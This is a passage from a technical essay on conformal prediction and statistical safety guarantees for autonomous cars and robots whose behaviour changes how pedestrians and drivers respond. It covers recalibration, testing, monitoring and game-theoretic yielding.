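The difficulty is that Δu depends on the new plan, which depends on r′. One solution is to try different values of r′, compute the plan for each, and search for the smallest that satisfies the inequality. The other is faster. If L_U limits how much the commands change per unit of change in the radius, then κ = β_T·L_U limits how much the errors can grow per unit of change in the radius, and the condition becomes r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|. Its smallest solution is

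- r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if the data call for a radius no larger than the current one;
- r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if they call for a larger one.

In the example, κ is 0.5, and the car reduces its radius from 1.2 m to (0.2 + 0.6)/1.5 = 0.53 m. The radius needed is then also 0.53 m, so the method reaches the stable radius in one step without passing through an unsafe one.

When the radius has to grow, the allowance must also cover the other agents' response to that growth. Suppose the current radius is 1.0 m, the current data require 1.2 m, and κ is again 0.5. The formula gives 1.4 m, an increase of 0.4 m. That increase could enlarge the errors by 0.2 m, which would raise the required radius from 1.2 m to 1.4 m. If κ were 1 or more, each added meter could enlarge the errors by at least a meter, and no larger radius would be certain to suffice. The linear model with s = 1.2 has the same problem.

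The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, that the next plan keeps its required distance with probability at least 1 − α, provided the planner finds a path. The method allows for chance in the sample by using a slightly stricter quantile. With 1,000 runs, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it takes the 939th smallest error instead of about the 900th. The guarantee applies to each round separately. Over 20 rounds with δ = 0.05, the allowed failure probabilities add up to 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that all 20 will be safe. For 95% confidence in all of them, δ would have to be 0.0025 per round.

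Staying safe in each round and converging are different requirements. In the worst case, the radius has to grow, and its distance to the stable radius can be multiplied by up to 2κ/(1 − κ) per round, so the proof of convergence requires κ to be below 1/3. When the radius shrinks, the factor is at most 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 for any κ below 1. Starting with a wide radius therefore makes convergence easier, in addition to being safer. Sampling errors can keep the radius from settling exactly, and the bound on the remaining error grows quickly as κ approaches 1/3. With κ = 0.3, the bound is ten times the error in q.

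### A pedestrian and five quadcopters

In the car–pedestrian simulation where a fixed radius had failed, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also tested ordinary recalibration, which used the radius computed from the latest data. Its coverage dropped to near zero in the early rounds and recovered once the radius had stabilized. A car with a wide margin barely disturbs the simulated pedestrian, so the errors are small and so is the recomputed radius. The car then drives closer, and coverage drops because the pedestrian moves out of the way. The two versions with an allowance started with a wide radius, reduced it, and kept their coverage at the target throughout.

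The quadcopter test used a safety filter that changed one quadcopter's commands as little as possible while keeping it clear of five others. It started with a radius of 8 m and κ = 0.6. The radius calculated from the first data was 1.31 m, so the update rule set the deployed radius to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 m. By the fifth update the radius was 1.02 m. Coverage stayed above 90%, and the quadcopter's score for progress toward its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.7. The convergence proof does not cover κ = 0.6, but while the radius was shrinking, its distance from the stable radius had to fall by at least 25% each round, apart from sampling error.

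According to the paper, ordinary recalibration ended with a lower score than the version with an allowance because that version reached a smaller radius. The allowance can't fully explain the difference, because it disappears when the radius stops changing, so both rules have the same stable radii. Either there were several stable radii and the rules reached different ones, or the difference came from sampling error or unfinished convergence.

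### What the per-round guarantee requires

The safe starting radius is easy to choose in a simulator. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest one large enough to be valid for any permitted plan. But on a busy street, a margin of 8 m around every pedestrian would leave the car no path.

The sensitivity constant, β_T, is harder to obtain. The paper derives it by following a change in the commands through time. The change moves the car, the car's new position affects the pedestrian's next step, and that displacement carries over into every later step. The resulting bound grows exponentially with the length of the plan. For the paper's simulated pedestrian, if the car stays at least 0.8 units away, the formula gives a β_T of about 190 over five seconds. So if the car changed its speed by one unit per second, the bound would allow the pedestrian to end up about 190 units from where they would otherwise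 have been. But the simulated pedestrian never avoids the car at more than one unit per second, so the difference can't exceed 10 units.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be far too conservative, and suggest estimating the constants from data. Engineers would try a range of radii, record the plans and the responses, and use the steepest slope between any two measurements. This adds another chance of error to the guarantee. Outside a simulator, it also brings back the original problem, because measuring the response to a small radius means driving with that radius before anyone knows it is safe. Starting with large radii and gradually trying smaller ones would help, except where behavior changes abruptly.

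The bound on how much the plan changes has a similar weakness. The paper proves it for convex planning problems with a single best solution. Staying outside a circle is not a convex constraint, since the car can pass on either side. A tiny change in the radius can make the car switch sides.

The theory also covers only open-loop plans, which fix the sequence of commands in advance. In both simulations, the machine avoided the positions forecast before the run and didn't use the others' actual positions to correct the forecast. When a car replans during the drive, its commands depend on what the pedestrian has just done, and the pedestrian responds to those commands, so a bound for fixed sequences no longer applies.

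Some of these conditions are easier to meet when the same engineers build all the machines. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the method to teams of robots that recalibrate together by exchanging messages with their neighbors. They reduce the errors in each mission to one score per type of robot. If at least four of five robots have to stay within their limits, the score is the fourth smallest of the five errors. Robots on the same mission can therefore influence one another without invalidating the proof, as long as separate missions are independent. Engineers can also inspect every robot's software, so they have a better basis for bounding a robot's response than a pedestrian's.

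### Predicting the response inside the planner

A planner can also account for the response before it acts. It predicts where a pedestrian would go for each path the planner might take, rather than making one forecast and then choosing a path. If the forecaster learns these reactions well, much of the response no longer appears as forecast error.

*SPARC* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses this by using a neural network to predict a pedestrian's next movement from the recorded motion of both the pedestrian and the car. Conformal prediction puts a region around that prediction, and a safety filter keeps the car out of it. In 100,000 simulated crossings, the collision rate fell from 11.2% without the filter to 1.6% with α, the permitted probability of an unsafe outcome, set to 0.15. *SPARC* divides the second rate by the first, gets 14.5%, and presents this as just under the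 permitted 15%. But that is the share of collisions that remain, which α does not limit. The 1.6% should be compared with 15% instead.

The experiment was also an easy test of whether the guarantee survives a change of controller. The calibration data came from cars driving at constant speed, while the filtered car changed its speed to avoid pedestrians. But the random part of a simulated pedestrian's movement had the same spread whatever the car did, and once the network had learned the average response, its remaining errors were mostly this noise.

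Some of the same researchers go further in *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025). Their forecaster takes the car's planned commands as an input, and the size of the safety margin also depends on the plan. They divide the possible situations into regions, for example by the car's speed, and calibrate each region separately. Within a region, they use a higher quantile of the errors to allow for the difference between the calibration data and the situations the car will meet. Suppose the target is 85%, a region spans 1 m/s, and the distribution of errors changes by at most 0.1 in total variation per m/s. The planner then uses the 95th percentile of the errors. If the distribution changed by 0.15 or more per m/s, the region would be too wide to support the guarantee.

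The planner works in two loops. The inner loop finds a good plan while holding the margins fixed. The outer loop looks up the margins for the new plan and checks whether the plan still satisfies them. If it doesn't, the planner returns to the previous plan, which was safe with its own margins. If it does, the planner either stops or tries to improve the plan. The planner thus resolves the circular dependency between plan and margins at every decision, without waiting for another round of data.

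In simulations with one, five and nine pedestrians, the two-loop planner succeeded in at least 99.5% of runs. A method that adjusts its margins during the drive based on its recent errors succeeded in 92.5% to 97%. With a second model of the car's motion, both methods succeeded every time, but the two-loop planner still drove about 22% to 31% faster. When Wang and colleagues removed the allowance for the shift between calibration and driving, about 3.5% of runs ended in collisions, compared with 0.3% when the allowance was large enough. Merging the regions also caused more collisions, because the many small errors at low speed hid the larger ones at high speed.

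The two-loop planner plans better but takes longer. It averaged 99 to 117 milliseconds per decision, while the simulated car was supposed to receive a new command every 100 milliseconds. The researchers consider this fast enough for a planner that leaves fine control to another program. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that an earlier version of the method needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of quantities describing the situation. Calibrating ten speed ranges is manageable, but ten ranges for each of six quantities would make a million regions.

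Conditioning forecasts on something observable can also help with other kinds of shift. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) train a model to generate artificial trajectories for the current traffic density or visibility, then use those trajectories to calibrate the margin. Their method addresses changes in the surroundings, not other agents' responses to the controller.

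Both planners that predict a pedestrian's response assume that the same situation always produces the same distribution of responses. That is reasonable within a single encounter, but it leaves out what people learn between encounters. Suppose a car approaches a crossing at 8 m/s while a pedestrian stands 1 m from the curb. In the first month, the pedestrian waits. A year later, having learned that this kind of car always stops, the same pedestrian steps out. The forecaster receives the same inputs both times, so it makes the same prediction, and only new data would reveal that the prediction is now wrong.

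## How much evidence a guarantee needs once others respond

The amount of new data needed depends on what the engineers promise. They can promise coverage at the equilibrium retraining would eventually reach, a low failure rate for a controller they have stopped changing, or a long-run average for a controller that keeps adjusting itself. A safety document might describe any of these as "95% safe", but the three guarantees need very different amounts of data and stop holding for different reasons.

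### Coverage at equilibrium

Mahrous and Di Pietro study equilibrium-valid coverage. The predicted region must contain the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α when people behave as they would around a performatively stable model. Engineers don't have to reach the stable model exactly. They retrain until they are close to it, deploy the result, collect fresh data on how people behave around it, and compute the conformal region from those data alone. If the deployed model is a distance h from the stable one, coverage at equilibrium is at least

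1 − α − Lh.

The transfer theorem says that coverage at equilibrium is at least the target minus Lh. It follows from the earlier bound on lost coverage, because the total variation distance between behavior around the deployed model and behavior at equilibrium is at most Lh. With L = 0.5, h = 0.1 and a 90% target, coverage at equilibrium is at least 85%.

The theorem assumes that people respond to the model's forecasts and not to the width of the region around each forecast. That is plausible for a bank, whose applicants react to its credit scores. But a car's safety radius also affects how others behave, so the engineers would have to treat the radius as part of the model and check it on data collected while the car drives with that radius.

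### Why feedback multiplies the data needed

Suppose a car forecasts the share θ of pedestrians who will wait at a crossing, and a higher forecast makes them more likely to wait. The share who wait is 0.085 + 0.9θ on Ash Street and 0.095 + 0.9θ on Birch Street. L is 0.9 on both streets, and the same forecast produces waiting rates only one percentage point apart. But the stable forecast is 85% on Ash Street and 95% on Birch Street, because repeated retraining compounds the small difference. At equilibrium, the prediction "this pedestrian will wait" therefore meets a 90% target only on Birch Street.

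When the car forecasts 90%, people wait 89.5% of the time on one kind of street and 90.5% on the other. Engineers need about 9,700 encounters to tell the two kinds of street apart with a 5% chance of error either way. If people didn't respond to forecasts, telling a rate of 85% from one of 95% would take about 90 encounters.

Mahrous and Di Pietro use a pair of environments like this to prove that, in the worst case, any method that gives informative regions needs the extra observations. The number needed grows as 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 times the usual number at L = 0.5, 11 times at 0.7 and 100 times at 0.9. Their own procedure achieves this rate only if the loss is smooth and strongly convex. Otherwise, their bound grows as 1/(1 − L)³, or 1,000 times at L = 0.9.

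At L = 1, the amount of evidence needed becomes infinite. Suppose the share of pedestrians who wait is always 0.1 percentage points below the forecast on Ash Street and 0.1 points above it on Birch Street, except at the ends of the range. Starting from 50%, retraining slowly lowers the forecast to 0.1% on Ash Street and raises it to 99.9% on Birch Street. The first outcomes are 49.9% and 50.1%, which an ordinary sample can't tell apart. However many encounters the engineers plan to record, there is a pair of streets whose difference is too small to detect with that many. The only prediction valid on both streets is that a pedestrian may or may not wait, which is useless. So once L is 1 or more, no procedure can guarantee both coverage and an informative region in every environment.

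### Simulations and credit scores

Simulations in the same paper support the predicted growth, though the increase is milder than predicted at small L. The researchers measured how many observations it took to bring the miss rate within two percentage points of its target. Their fitted line gives about 200 observations at L = 0 and 1,290 at L = 0.7. This is a sixfold increase rather than the predicted elevenfold, because some of the observations are needed regardless of feedback. In their version of the example with L = 1, the procedure failed in most runs at every sample size they tried. With 5,000 observations or more, it almost always gave the useless answer that anything could happen.

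Another experiment used real credit records with simulated applicants who changed their features in response to the model. Regions calibrated on the historical records fell well below their 90% target as the response grew stronger. Regions calibrated after retraining stayed close to 90%, but were much wider when the response was strong. The experiment compared only these two procedures, so it can't separate the benefit of approaching equilibrium from the benefit of using newer data.

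### What L leaves out

L depends on the unit used to measure distance between models, so the predicted amount of extra data does too. The trial of two safety radii gave an L of about 0.28 per meter, which would roughly double the data needed. Measuring the radius in centimeters would reduce the increase to under 1%, and measuring it in kilometers would put L far above the threshold of 1, in the impossible range, even though nothing on the street has changed. That threshold makes sense in the two-street examples because the forecast and the outcome are both probabilities.

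L also doesn't depend on the direction of the response. If a higher forecast made people less likely to wait, so that the shares were a − 0.9θ and a + 0.01 − 0.9θ, the one-point difference would shrink to about half a point at equilibrium. L would still be 0.9, but engineers would need less data than without feedback.

The impossibility result is about a whole class of environments. L is an upper limit, so the class with L up to 1 includes streets where nobody responds. On a single street with L = 1, enough data may well show which way the forecasts are heading. If the estimate of L is above 1, engineers can't rely on the general guarantee on that street. In that case, Mahrous and Di Pietro sensibly recommend limiting how strongly forecasts affect decisions instead of collecting more data.

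An L below 1 doesn't ensure that retraining settles, although the paper treats it as sufficient when there are finitely many models. Suppose a car can forecast "waits", "crosses" or "unsure". The loss is 1 for a wrong forecast, 0 for a right one and always 0.45 for "unsure". After a forecast of "waits", 60% of pedestrians cross, compared with 40% after "crosses" and 50% after "unsure". Only "unsure" is stable. If any two forecasts count as one unit apart, L is 0.2. But the best fit after "waits" is "crosses", and the best fit after "crosses" is "waits", so retraining alternates between them forever. The proof in the paper's appendix works once the model is close enough to the stable one. For earlier rounds, the claim that the excess loss keeps falling is unproved, and it is false in this example.

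For models with continuous parameters, the paper adds the condition Lβ/γ < 1, where β and γ are the greatest and least curvature of the loss. It takes the convergence result from *Performative Prediction*, which measures sensitivity by Wasserstein distance, and applies it to sensitivity measured by total variation. The two measures can differ even in the paper's simulation model, where the outcome is normal with mean 0.3 + bθ and standard deviation 1. With b = 1.5, L is only 0.6, and β and γ are equal under squared loss, so the condition holds. Yet each round of retraining leaves the forecast 1.5 times as far from its stable value as before. Engineers should therefore check convergence directly, for example by comparing three successive models, before they use L to decide how much data to collect.

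### Testing one frozen controller

Engineers can avoid these difficulties by giving up the guarantee about equilibrium. They fix the software, the forecaster, the radius and every threshold, wait until people's behavior settles, and then count failures. The car can still react during an encounter because each trial covers the whole encounter, including everyone's reactions.

If the true failure rate were 1% or more, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 independent trials would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%. So 299 trials without a failure put the rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives the exact solution as 298.07, rounded up. A hundred trials without a failure would give only about 63% confidence. This holds for any L, because L describes how behavior differs between settings and the test uses only one setting. The controller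 doesn't have to be at equilibrium, and a failure can be defined as whatever event matters most, such as coming within a meter of someone.

The engineers have to set the number of trials and the number of failures allowed before they start testing. *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010) gives the calculation for identical, independent trials when some failures are allowed. Allowing one failure raises the number of trials from 299 to 473. But if the engineers plan for 299 and extend the test to 473 only after seeing a failure, a controller with a 1% failure rate has two chances to pass, and the confidence drops to about 92%. Testing one version after another until one passes is worse, because with ten versions that each fail 1% of the time, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

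A few hundred encounters can support a claim about how often the car breaks its required distance, but a claim about deaths needs far more evidence because deaths are rare. *Certified Control* (2021) cites a figure of 275 million miles for 95% confidence that automated cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that evidence from design and verification can substantially reduce the testing required.

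### What makes the test result expire

Any change to the controller ends the guarantee, even one that looks like an improvement, because people may respond differently to the new version. For example, a better forecaster lets the car drive closer to people, who may then become harder to predict. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires testing on the same version of the software.

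People can also keep learning after the test. Suppose a new car fails in 0.2% of encounters during its first month, and in 3% a year later, once pedestrians have learned that it always gives way. In the first month, it would have a 55% chance of passing the 299-trial test, and a pass would be correct for that month. A year later, its failure rate would be three times the tested limit, even though none of its settings had changed.

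The trials may also be less independent than they look. If the engineers record about 10 encounters on each of 30 days, and whether a whole day goes well depends on the weather, they have only 30 independent trials. From 30 clean days, they can conclude only that fewer than about 10% of days are bad. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated that when an assessor has some doubt about independence, worst-case confidence first rises and then falls toward zero as clean decisions accumulate, because a very long clean run may only mean that conditions stayed easy.

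### Keeping the average on target

A controller can instead adjust its radius after every encounter. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple rule for this. The controller keeps a working failure level, which starts at the target α, and sets its radius from past errors at that level. After each encounter, it updates the level:

new level = old level + step × (α − miss),

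where miss is 1 if the person left the region and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and a step of 0.01, a hit raises the level by 0.001, which narrows the radius slightly, and a miss lowers it by 0.009, which widens the radius. One miss therefore cancels nine hits.

If the level falls below 0, the radius becomes infinite and the next encounter can't be a miss. If it rises above 1, the region is empty and the next encounter must be a miss. The level therefore never leaves the range from −0.01 to 1.01. Adding up all the updates shows that after T encounters, the average miss rate differs from the target by at most

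(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + step) / (T × step),

where α₁ is the starting level. Starting at 0.1, the bound after 1,000 encounters is 0.91/10 = 0.091. The proof makes no assumption about behavior, so it covers people who respond to the controller in any way at all.

The same proof limits excess misses much more tightly than the 19% miss rate suggests, which would be a weak guarantee. The level starts only 0.11 above its lowest possible value, so misses can exceed the target by at most 0.11/0.01 = 11, for a total of at most 111 in 1,000 encounters. The 19% figure comes from the limit on how far misses can fall below the target, where the radius is wider than necessary.

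The guarantee depends on the car being able to use an infinite radius, which in practice means keeping away from everyone. A car already moving at speed can't do that. If the engineers cap the radius at 2 m, people can keep leaving the region, and the bound no longer holds.

A larger step tracks changes faster but makes the radius fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 to forecast stock market volatility, and coverage stayed near 90% over two-year windows, even for stocks where a fixed level failed badly during the 2008 financial crisis. A larger step would also have worked, but with more fluctuation.

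If the step stays constant, the fluctuation never stops, because every encounter changes the level even when people's behavior is completely stable. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that this is partly a result of controlling the average too tightly. With a true miss rate of 10%, chance alone moves the number of misses in 10,000 encounters by about 30 in either direction. The adaptive rule above permits an excess of only 11, so after bad luck it has to widen the radius more than conditions require. The paper proves that this extra widening can be avoided if the average may stray from its target by about 1/√T. Its method uses the ordinary conformal radius and overrides it only when the average is about to leave the permitted range.

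### When the misses happen

Suppose every tenth encounter is at a busy crossing, where the person always leaves the region, while the other nine are easy and the person always stays inside it. Together, the nine hits raise the level by 0.009, and the miss lowers it by 0.009, so the level doesn't drift. The average miss rate is exactly 10%, as promised, but coverage at the busy crossing is zero.

The long-run average can also be right when the regions are useless, as *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out. For example, a controller could use an infinite radius nine times out of ten and a radius of zero the tenth time. *conformalForecast* (2026), which describes a software package for such methods, notes that long-run calibration doesn't imply coverage in every local window.

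The controller can also become less careful when pedestrians stay inside their regions. After 100 such encounters in a row, the level rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and the car drives closer to them. It keeps getting closer until one of them leaves the region.

*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024) applies a similar update to a robot moving among pedestrians. It limits an average loss rather than the number of misses. The loss is positive when the robot's safety constraint was too loose and negative when it was stricter than necessary, so extra caution in an empty square can offset a dangerous moment in a crowd. The bound also assumes that some setting is conservative enough to bring the loss down whatever the pedestrians do. Huriot and Sibai tested the method on recordings of pedestrians, who couldn't respond to the robot.

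Engineers can reduce the problem by keeping separate levels for busy crossings, high speeds and other dangerous conditions, but each level then needs enough encounters of its own. With 20 encounters at a busy crossing, a limit of 11 misses above the target would allow 13 misses, or 65% of the encounters.

### Monitoring after release

For a frozen controller, monitoring shows when the test result no longer describes people's behavior. Salako and Muhammad recommend logging enough about each decision to judge it later. For a predictive safety controller, the log should contain:

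- the software version and every setting, including the radius;
- what the sensors recorded, what the controller forecast, and where the people actually went;
- the place, time, weather, speed and traffic density;
- whether the controller intervened, and whether any error was a missed danger or a false alarm.

Salako and Muhammad calculated how many further failure-free decisions an assessor would need to regain confidence after a single failure. The number depends on the type of failure, and in one of their examples, ignoring the type made it about a thousand times too small.

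Interventions make the log harder to interpret. If the car brakes for a pedestrian and nobody is hurt, the log doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Engineers can simulate the same moment without braking, but they need a model of how the pedestrian would have responded.

The controller should be retested after any change to it, or when its surroundings change. For example, many more automated cars on the same streets would give people more opportunities to learn. It should also be retested when its miss rate is too high to be chance. With a 10% target, 500 independent encounters should produce about 50 misses, and more than 70 would be very unlikely. If the true rate had risen to 15%, about seven in ten such checks would find more than 70 misses.

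Clusters of misses are a warning even if the total is normal. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that misses at different times are independent when the data are exchangeable and the method keeps updating on all past cases. Misses are also independent with a frozen radius if encounters are independent. With a 10% miss rate, about 10 of every 100 misses should then be followed immediately by another. If 25 are, something connects them, such as a particular crossing or a group of people who have learned how the car behaves.

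A first release is harder to justify because large-scale deployment is the only way to resolve some of the uncertainty, as *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues. Engineers can limit the risk by starting with a wide radius and reducing it in stages, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for how far each stage can reduce the radius. At each stage, α must be at least the sum of the miss rate that the new radius would have had on the latest data, an allowance for sampling error, and an allowance for people's response.

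Suppose the car now uses a radius of 2.0 m, α is 10%, and the sampling allowance is 2 percentage points. The engineers assume that people's responses could raise the miss rate by as much as 10 points for each meter they cut from the radius. On the latest data, a radius of 1.6 m would have missed 3% of the time. The total is 3 + 2 + 4 = 9%, so the engineers can try that radius. A radius of 1.5 m would have missed 4%, for a total of 11%, so they can't go that far yet. They deploy 1.6 m, wait for behavior to settle, and repeat the calculation with fresh data. They stop when the next reduction would be too small to be worthwhile.

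Every stage stays within α with a chosen probability if the allowance for people's response is large enough. Controlling a risk measure is the same as guaranteeing coverage when the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, which answers Mahrous and Di Pietro's objection that the two differ. The response allowance is the weaker point, because engineers have to choose it from what they know about the street. They should therefore freeze the final controller and test it on new encounters, since that test doesn't depend on the allowance.

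The early stages of deployment should put many cars in one district instead of a few cars in every district. Someone who meets an automated car once a month has little chance to learn how it behaves, so a thinly spread pilot could pass every test and still provide little evidence about safety on a street where every third car is automated.

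## Checking whether a stable outcome is safe

Once recalibration settles, the forecasts match people's behavior, but that behavior may be more dangerous than it was before the controller was deployed. Engineers therefore have to assess the harm separately.

### How always yielding leads people to push

*Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2023) models a large population of people who repeatedly meet automated machines. In each encounter, the person and the machine both choose whether to yield or push ahead. Each gets a reward that depends on both choices, and there is a small risk of a crash. Over many encounters, people move toward whichever choice has brought higher rewards. They don't notice the crash risk, because crashes are too rare for anyone to learn the odds from experience.

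Each encounter is a game of chicken, like Millard-Ball's street crossing, because each agent does better by pushing when the other yields and by yielding when the other pushes.

Suppose the machine always yields. A person who pushes then earns more than a person who yields, however many other people push, because people in this model meet only machines. The share of people who yield therefore falls, and it can stop falling only when nobody yields. An extended version of the paper, by Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2022), proves this for three ways of learning and any mixture of them: copying someone who did better, switching to a choice that beats the average, and switching to the better of the two choices.

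Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Shirado and Christakis (2020) as evidence that people behave this way. Shirado and Christakis placed bots in a network of people playing a cooperation game, and most people eventually stopped cooperating with bots that always cooperated. But road data have not yet shown whether drivers exploit cautious cars in the same way.

### The stop-sign case

The paper's main example is an encounter at a stop sign, with these rewards and risks:

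| Choices | Rewards | Crash risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 65.51 each | 0.00078 |
| One pushes | 96.80 for pushing, 17.93 for yielding | 0.00109 |
| Both push | −69.23 each | 0.00147 |

If the machine always yields, a person earns 96.80 by pushing and 65.51 by yielding. In the simulation, 90% of people yield at the start, and the risk is about 0.00081. As people learn to push, the risk rises by about a third, to 0.00109, and stays there, even though the machine's policy hasn't changed.

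A machine that sometimes pushes makes pushing less attractive to people. If it yields with probability p, a person who yields earns 65.51p + 17.93(1 − p) on average, and a person who pushes earns 96.80p − 69.23(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 0.736. If people and machines both yield about 74% of the time, neither side can gain by changing, so this is a mixed equilibrium. Both sides then yield in 54% of encounters, only one pushes in 39%, and both push, the worst combination, in 7%. The average risk is still lower than with a machine that always yields, at 0.00095.

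### Steering people toward yielding

Zhang and colleagues propose a policy that does better than either of these. The machine yields with probability

0.736 − G × (target share − current share),

where the shares are of people who yield and G is a positive constant, set to 1 in the simulation. For the stop sign, the target is that everyone yields. When 90% of people yield, the machine yields 63.6% of the time. That is below the break-even rate of 73.6%, so yielding pays people more than pushing and the share who yield grows. Once everyone yields, the machine yields at the break-even rate, and the risk is 0.736 × 0.00078 + 0.264 × 0.00109 = 0.00086. That is 21% lower than with a machine that always yields.

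At the break-even rate, people earn 52.9 whether they yield or push. They keep yielding because the machine pushes more as soon as some of them stop. Holding the machine at 70% would give them a definite reason to yield and would raise the risk only to 0.00087.

This improvement lowers people's average reward from 96.80, when the machine always yields, to 52.9, while the machine's rises from 17.9 to 73.8. The paper calls the outcome optimal because the combined reward is higher and the risk is lower, but a pedestrian or driver might reasonably object to how it divides the reward.

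The steering phase is also dangerous. If 90% of people yield at the start, the risk under the steering policy begins at 0.00093, compared with 0.00081 for a machine that always yields. If only half of them yield, it begins at 0.00120. The starting risk is highest, at 0.00147, when nearly everyone pushes, which is the situation a cautious fleet would leave behind. The formula then gives a negative probability of yielding, so in practice the machine always pushes. Offsetting the added risk from each month at that level would take about 1.7 months in the steered outcome. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that early effects can matter for safety and leave them to future work.

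Steering also requires control of most of the machines that people meet. Suppose two companies have fleets of equal size that people can't tell apart, and one company's cars always yield. The other company's cars would have to yield less than 47% of the time to bring the average below the break-even rate. If more than 74% of the automated cars always yielded, the rest couldn't steer people even if they never yielded. Waymo made its whole fleet more assertive, but a company can't do that to its competitors' cars.

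### The case for always yielding

The stop sign is one of four types of encounter in the paper. Compared with both sides yielding, the types differ in whether a single push raises or lowers the combined reward, and whether it raises or lowers the risk. The table gives the crash risk per 10,000 encounters, calculated from the paper's figures. In the last column, everyone yields and the machine yields at the break-even rate.

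| Example | Machine always yields | Mixed equilibrium | People steered to yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 10.9 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Narrow road with falling rocks | 13.4 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Lane change | 7.3 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| High-speed lane change | 4.4 | 6.7 | 4.6 |

Always yielding is the safest policy on the narrow road and in the high-speed lane change. In the ordinary lane change, steering reduces the risk by only about 0.3%, which the extended version calls negligible. The machine would have to push almost every time to achieve that, so the two sides would swap roles. That leaves one type out of four in which always yielding is clearly worse.

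Zhang and colleagues took the rewards and risks from a simulation of two vehicles passing on a narrow road with gravel beside it, not from a real stop sign. They varied the settings to produce all four types. A vehicle's reward is the distance it travels minus the fuel it uses to accelerate. It can crash only by driving too fast on the gravel, so the risk leaves out collisions between the two vehicles, the main danger at a stop sign. The simulation also defines the crash probability only up to a constant factor, so the ratios between outcomes are more informative than the rates themselves.

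The result also depends on people ignoring the crash risk. When the machine always yields at the stop sign, a person gains 31.29 more by pushing and adds 0.00031 to the risk of a crash. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a person who considered the risk would stop pushing if they counted a crash as a loss of more than about 100,000, roughly a thousand times the reward for pushing. A person could easily count a serious injury as a loss that large.

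However people learn, always yielding also has the advantage of ruling out encounters in which both sides push, the riskiest combination in all four types. At the stop sign, it keeps the risk at or below 0.00109 whatever people do, whereas the risk would be 0.00119 if people kept pushing against a machine that yields 73.6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues have shown that caution can make a street more dangerous in the long run, but they haven't shown that it usually does.

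### When several outcomes are stable

The mixed equilibrium at the stop sign would not last if both sides moved toward whichever choice worked better for them. If people pushed slightly more than 26% of the time, machines would do better by yielding, and the more machines yielded, the more people would gain by pushing. This would continue until people always pushed and machines always yielded. A small change in the other direction would end with the roles reversed. Both outcomes are stable and have a risk of 0.00109, but if each side expects the outcome that favors it, both push, and the risk is 0.00147. *Noncooperative Coordination via a Trading-based Auction* (2025) describes the same danger for machines that settle on different equilibria.

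The starting mix can decide which outcome a population reaches. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives an example with developers who always work either safely or unsafely. Unsafe developers earn more but lose everything with probability p. If p is between 0.515 and 0.921, an all-safe population and an all-unsafe population are both stable. With the paper's payoffs and p = 0.7, a population that starts with more than 40% safe developers becomes entirely safe, and one that starts with less than 40% becomes entirely unsafe.

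Two stable outcomes can also differ in how well they withstand mistakes. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a car approaching a father and daughter who want to cross the street. The car can maintain its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. The game has three equilibria: the car maintains its speed and the family waits, the car stops and the family crosses, or both sides randomize. The car does best when it maintains its speed and the family waits, but if the family crosses anyway, the payoffs are −50 for the car and −100 for the family. Once 3% of pedestrians cross when they should wait, slowing down gives the car a better average payoff than maintaining its speed.

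A car that was certain the family would wait would maintain its speed, so slowing down while the family waits isn't an equilibrium in the usual sense. Lanzetti and colleagues therefore have each side choose the best response to the worst behavior within a set distance of what it expects. When each side allows for an 11% to 65% chance that the other departs from its expected choice, slowing down and waiting is the only equilibrium. From about 66%, the car stops and the family waits, so nobody moves. The payoffs are invented, but the example shows why engineers should check how much harm a few unexpected choices would cause in each stable outcome.

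A planner can also choose among equilibria directly. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that searches the possible joint movements of several vehicles and discards any in which one vehicle could do better by changing only its own path. From the rest, it picks the one that minimizes a cost function that engineers write. In a merge across two lanes, changing the function's weights produced four different equilibria, from an aggressive merge to an over-cautious one. If every vehicle uses the same function and it has a single best solution, they all choose the same equilibrium. Human drivers don't run the planner, though, and Engle and colleagues note that vehicles may abandon an equilibrium that favors others. The method also covers only single encounters, so it doesn't account for habits that people form over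 months.

### Retraining for accuracy can lead to the worst outcome

Ordinary retraining does not favor the safer of two stable outcomes. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) studies a group that risks disaster unless enough members cooperate, and each member must give something up to cooperate. A forecaster publishes a prediction of who will cooperate, and the members respond to it.

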